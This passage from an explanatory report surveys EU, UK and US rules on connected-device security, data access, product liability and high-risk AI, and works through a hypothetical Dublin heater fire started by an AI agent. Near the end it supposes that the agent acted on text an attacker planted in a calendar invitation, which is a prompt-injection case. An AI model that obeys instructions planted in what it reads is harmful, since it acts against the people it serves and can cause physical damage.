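The December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial equipment is voluntary for plant operators. Most of the binding rules are European, and several start to apply only in 2027 or 2028.

| Duty | Law | Who has to comply | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid shared default passwords | UK product security regime | Makers, importers and sellers | Since April 2024 |
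| Protect cars from attack | UN Regulation 155 | Carmakers | All new EU cars since July 2024 |
| Keep Chinese and Russian technology out of connected cars | US Commerce Department rule | Carmakers and importers | Software from model year 2027, hardware from 2030 |
| Secure essential services | NIS2 Directive (EU) | Mostly medium and large operators | National laws were due in October 2024 |
| Give owners their devices' data | Data Act (EU) | Makers and other data holders | Since September 2025 |
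| Report exploited flaws | Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Device and software makers | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Build secure products and keep them secure | Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Device and software makers | From 11 December 2027 |
| Compensate people harmed by defective products, including software | Product Liability Directive (EU) | Makers and some suppliers | Products first sold after 9 December 2026 |
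| Control high-risk AI in infrastructure | AI Act (EU) | AI suppliers and the organisations using it | From 2 December 2027 |
| Control high-risk AI in regulated products | AI Act (EU) | AI suppliers and the organisations using it | From 2 August 2028 |

### Secure products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a network or another device, from baby monitors to PLCs. Cars and medical devices have separate rules. Makers must report severe security incidents and any flaws that attackers are already exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification. A final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw, or within a month for an incident.

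The duty to report exploited flaws covers devices sold before the law existed. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, explains that the duty continues after a maker stops supporting a product, although makers don't have to search their old products for flaws. If Danfoss had learned that the French intruders were exploiting a flaw in its obsolete refrigeration controllers, the act would have required the company to report the flaw within 24 hours, but not to fix it.

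Much broader requirements apply to new products from December 2027. Makers may not sell a product with a known exploitable flaw, and its default settings must be secure. They must provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time, and tell buyers the month and year when support ends. The European Union's published text allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

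Makers can usually assess their own products. Makers of door locks, security cameras and home assistants, which the act classes as "important", must either follow an approved standard or have an outside body check the product. An ordinary connected heater is not in that class.

The UK's requirements are simpler. They ban universal default and easily guessed passwords and require makers to publish how to report security problems and the minimum period for updates, according to the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Regulations*. The maker chooses that period, so it can be short. Cooley's *European Tech Regulation* gives the maximum fine as £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Makers declare their own compliance, and InterTradeIreland, a trade body, notes that the law requires no outside testing.

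The United States has a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, but it does not yet appear on products. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) paused the programme in June 2025 over the ties between its administrator, UL Solutions, and China. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that UL Solutions withdrew that December. The FCC named the ioXt Alliance as its replacement in April 2026.

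The FCC now hopes to have labels on products in 2027. It has proposed that makers renew their certification every three years, and is considering more frequent checks for cameras and children's products. The public can comment until 23 December, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) points out that a label would not protect a maker from lawsuits, which may discourage some makers. Since 2020, California has required connected devices to have reasonable security, such as a unique password for each device.

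### Cars, and where their technology comes from

Under UN Regulation 155, a carmaker cannot get approval to sell a model until an authority has checked how the company manages cybersecurity. The company must identify risks, including those from its suppliers, and keep watching for attacks after the cars are on the road. The regulation also covers the servers that communicate with the cars. The EU, Japan and others apply it, but the United States does not.

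The US Commerce Department's rule of January 2025 bans the sale of passenger cars whose communication or self-driving software has certain links to China or Russia, and later extends the ban to communication hardware. Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to keep intruders out but does little about a maker that misuses its own remote access. The American rule addresses that risk, but only for makers from those two countries. It also exempts heavier vehicles, so it would not apply to a bus like the one Oslo's transport company tested.

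The FCC has taken a similar approach to other devices. It added foreign-made consumer routers to its list of banned equipment in March 2026 and added connected power inverters and advanced robots in July, according to Mondaq's *The FCC’s Next Move On Supply Chain Security* (2026). Makers can apply for exemptions while they move production to the United States. But moving production does not fix weak factory passwords such as "admin", which make a router easy to hijack.

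### Essential services, and the American water dispute

The EU's NIS2 Directive applies to organisations that run services such as electricity, transport and drinking water. They must manage security risks, including those from suppliers. They must also report significant incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Senior managers must approve the security measures and can be held liable for failures. In May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 countries, including France and Germany, that they had not fully turned the directive into national law.

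NIS2 would not have applied to many of the French shops. It covers food wholesalers and industrial food producers but not retailers as such, and it exempts most small businesses, so a butcher with an exposed freezer controller has no duty under it.

In March 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to introduce security checks for water systems. It told states to include cybersecurity in sanitary surveys, the inspections that community water systems normally have every three years. Its checklist covered factory passwords and equipment exposed to the internet.

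Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued the EPA, joined by two industry groups, the American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association. They argued that the EPA had imposed a new legal requirement through a memo, without the public consultation that a formal rule requires. Congress had already addressed the subject in 2018 by requiring water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks. The opponents added that small utilities could not afford the work, that state inspectors lacked the expertise, and that published inspection reports might help attackers.

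A federal court suspended the memo in July 2023, and the EPA withdrew it in October. About six weeks later, intruders got into the controller near Aliquippa, which still had its factory password.

The objection about procedure was serious, but it didn't concern whether the checks would work. The objection about expertise is stronger for complicated attacks than for simple ones, since an inspector needs little training to ask whether anyone has changed a password. On a three-year cycle, inspectors would have visited nearly every community system by the attacks of July 2026, but nobody can know how many utilities would have acted on the findings. The industry groups have instead proposed that a body led by the water sector write binding standards under the EPA's supervision, an arrangement similar to the one the electricity industry already has.

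### AI that runs equipment

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The act gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant only for automation, convenience or better performance, even if it controls something.

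Some AI with direct control of equipment may therefore fall outside the strictest rules. An AI that detects dangerous pressure in a water main would probably be high-risk even if it could only sound an alarm. An AI that sets pump speeds to save electricity might not be, even though a mistake could cut off a town's water. Google's data-centre cooling also looks like performance optimisation. A distillation column like the one at ENEOS Materials is not on the infrastructure list, though rules on industrial equipment could still apply to it.

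The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, monitor its behaviour, override it and stop it safely. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. It does not limit how many systems one person may oversee or set a response time, so a company could comply with the wording even if that person has too much to watch.

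Keeping a person involved does not take a system out of the high-risk category, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, which summarises the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. A supplier also can't avoid the rules by splitting one system among several agents, because regulators would assess linked agents together if they served a high-risk purpose.

The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for infrastructure, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products. Its stated reasons are that technical standards and national supervisors were not in place on time. Companies can reasonably complain about having to meet requirements before the standards are published, but they can sell and use the AI before the duties apply.

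These provisions mostly don't apply to robotaxis. The AI Act lists cars separately, so the requirements for AI in cars are meant to come through vehicle-approval law.

### Data and liability

Under the EU's Data Act, the owner of a connected device can get free access to the data it generates and can tell the maker to share that data with another company. The maker may use non-personal data only under a contract with the owner, and privacy law still governs personal data. A carmaker that enrolled drivers the way the FTC alleged General Motors did would have trouble defending itself under these rules.

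Companies the EU has designated as digital "gatekeepers", including Google's parent and Amazon, cannot receive data through this right. An owner could use the right to send a heater's readings to a small AI company but not to Google. The Data Act also gives no right to send commands, so the maker can still decide which outside agents may switch the heater on.

The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation after a product causes harm. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A maker can be liable for a bad update, or for failing to provide one needed for safety. If the technology is too complicated for the injured person to prove the case, a court can presume that the product was defective.

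### A fire in the study

Suppose a family in Dublin buys a connected electric heater in September 2028, links it to a home platform, and connects an AI agent from a third company. From work, the father asks the agent to have the study warm by six. Nobody has hacked any of these products, but the heater has laundry drying on it when the agent switches it on. The fire damages the family's house and a neighbour's.

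The maker must sell a heater that is safe in normal and foreseeable use. Because it advertised remote control, it should expect people to switch the heater on without looking at it. A court would also consider how the heater works with other connected products. If the heater had no cut-out for blocked airflow, the family would have a good case. If it had a working cut-out, the maker could point to its instructions not to cover the heater, but a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

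The Cyber Resilience Act would probably add little to the family's case. It requires products to protect commands from unauthorised manipulation, but this command came through the father's own account. It also requires devices to record relevant activity, which might show who or what switched the heater on, but users can opt out of the recording, so the record may not exist.

The platform passed on a valid command, but the family could argue that it should have asked for confirmation before letting an agent turn on a heater in an empty house, much as Google blocks agents from unlocking doors. Google warns that connected agents may behave unexpectedly, but a company cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability under the directive. It is less clear whether the platform also counts as part of the heater. That depends partly on whether the heater needs the platform to work and how far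 the heater's maker controls the connection. If it does, the maker could be liable for the platform's defects too.

The AI company's agent counts as a product under the liability directive even if it runs entirely in the cloud. But Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that software that users only access remotely usually falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. If the company also supplied an app, the act would cover the app and perhaps the cloud service behind it. Companies whose agents do the same thing could therefore have different security duties.

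The AI Act's high-risk rules probably would not apply to the agent. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, most smart-home appliances intended for comfort or convenience are not high-risk. AI that adjusts combustion in a gas appliance is high-risk because a failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. An electric heater covered in laundry can also start a fire, but the supplier did not design the agent for heaters or for any safety function. The draft predates the July amendment, so the final guidelines may classify some systems differently.

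The hardest question is whether the agent was defective. It did what the father asked, and he knew more about the laundry than it did. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, but the directive does not set an acceptable error rate. A court might accept an agent that switches on the wrong lamp once in a hundred times, but not one that causes a fire once in a million. It might also decide that an agent should never switch on a heater in an empty room without checking a camera or asking someone.

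As a private user, the father has no duties under the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act. Ordinary negligence law still applies to him, and a court can reduce his compensation if he was partly at fault. Suppose his house suffered €80,000 of damage and the neighbour's €120,000, and the court considers him 25% responsible. He could recover

€80,000 × 0.75 = €60,000.

The neighbour could claim the full €120,000 from any company the court finds liable, and that company could then try to recover a share from the others. The neighbour might also sue the father. In practice, insurers would probably pay first and argue later about how to divide the cost.

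Now suppose the agent acted because of text that an attacker had planted in a calendar invitation. If the agent was defective, the AI company could still be liable for the whole loss, because the attacker's involvement does not reduce the company's liability to the victims. The company's duty to report the attack under the Cyber Resilience Act again depends on whether the agent is a covered product or only a cloud service. The heater had no flaw, so its maker would have none to report.

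The directive exempts free, open-source software developed outside any business, so the family would have fewer companies to claim from if the platform were software of that kind. A claim based on carelessness would follow national law, because in 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal for common EU rules on such claims involving AI. In the United States, the outcome would depend mainly on state law.

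### Small makers, old devices and weak enforcement

Security rules cost small makers more per device. If testing and paperwork for one heater model cost €100,000, that adds €50 to each heater for a company that sells 2,000, but only 10 cents for one that sells a million. The Cyber Resilience Act gives small firms some relief, for instance by exempting them from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The Data Act exempts most of them from its data-sharing duties.

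Exempting small makers from the security requirements themselves would be harder to justify, because attackers can use a camera from a ten-person company in a botnet as easily as one from a much larger company. The Commission, which proposed the act, forecast in 2022 that it would cost companies about €29 billion and save €180 billion to €290 billion a year by preventing incidents.

Old devices are a bigger gap. Products sold before December 2027 have to meet the new security requirements only if someone substantially modifies them, and an ordinary security update normally doesn't count. If shops replace a tenth of their old refrigeration controllers each year, the share still in use after five years will be

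0.9⁵ ≈ 59%,

and after ten years about 35%. Requiring makers to repair everything they ever sold would be unrealistic, since some no longer exist and some devices can't accept updates. But operators could still disconnect old equipment from the public internet, which the law could require of them without involving the maker.

Enforcement is difficult because most makers certify themselves and many cheap products come from companies with no office in Europe. A large fine does little to deter a seller that can close its online shop and open another. EU authorities can buy products under a false identity to check them, and can order products off the market, but they will need staff to do this for thousands of models. Many firms may also break the rules because they don't know them. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar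 with the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Evidence that the laws have worked

The clearest effect of Regulation 155 so far is on which cars people can buy. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 instead of redesigning its electronics to comply. This shows that carmakers take the regulation seriously, but not that it has prevented any attacks.

The UK now requires makers of household devices to publish a way for researchers to report security flaws. The security consultancy Copper Horse found that the share of makers who do so rose from about a tenth in 2018 to about a third in 2024. Most of that period was before the UK rules took effect, though makers knew they were coming. A reporting page improves security only if the company fixes the flaws people report.

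The UK's ban on shared default passwords should make attacks like Mirai harder, but it would have done less to protect the television boxes that Kimwolf infected, which had a different main weakness. There is still no good measurement of how many break-ins the ban has prevented. Researchers could compare the same models bought in countries with and without the ban, but many makers sell one version everywhere, so they might find no difference even if the ban worked.

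The main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act take effect in a year, and the Commission's first evaluation is due in December 2030. Until then, the reports that makers have had to file since September may show which devices attackers exploit most.

Other laws can also make devices less secure. The European rules on temperature records may have done so in the French shops, although a recorder inside the shop could have kept those records without an exposed control page.
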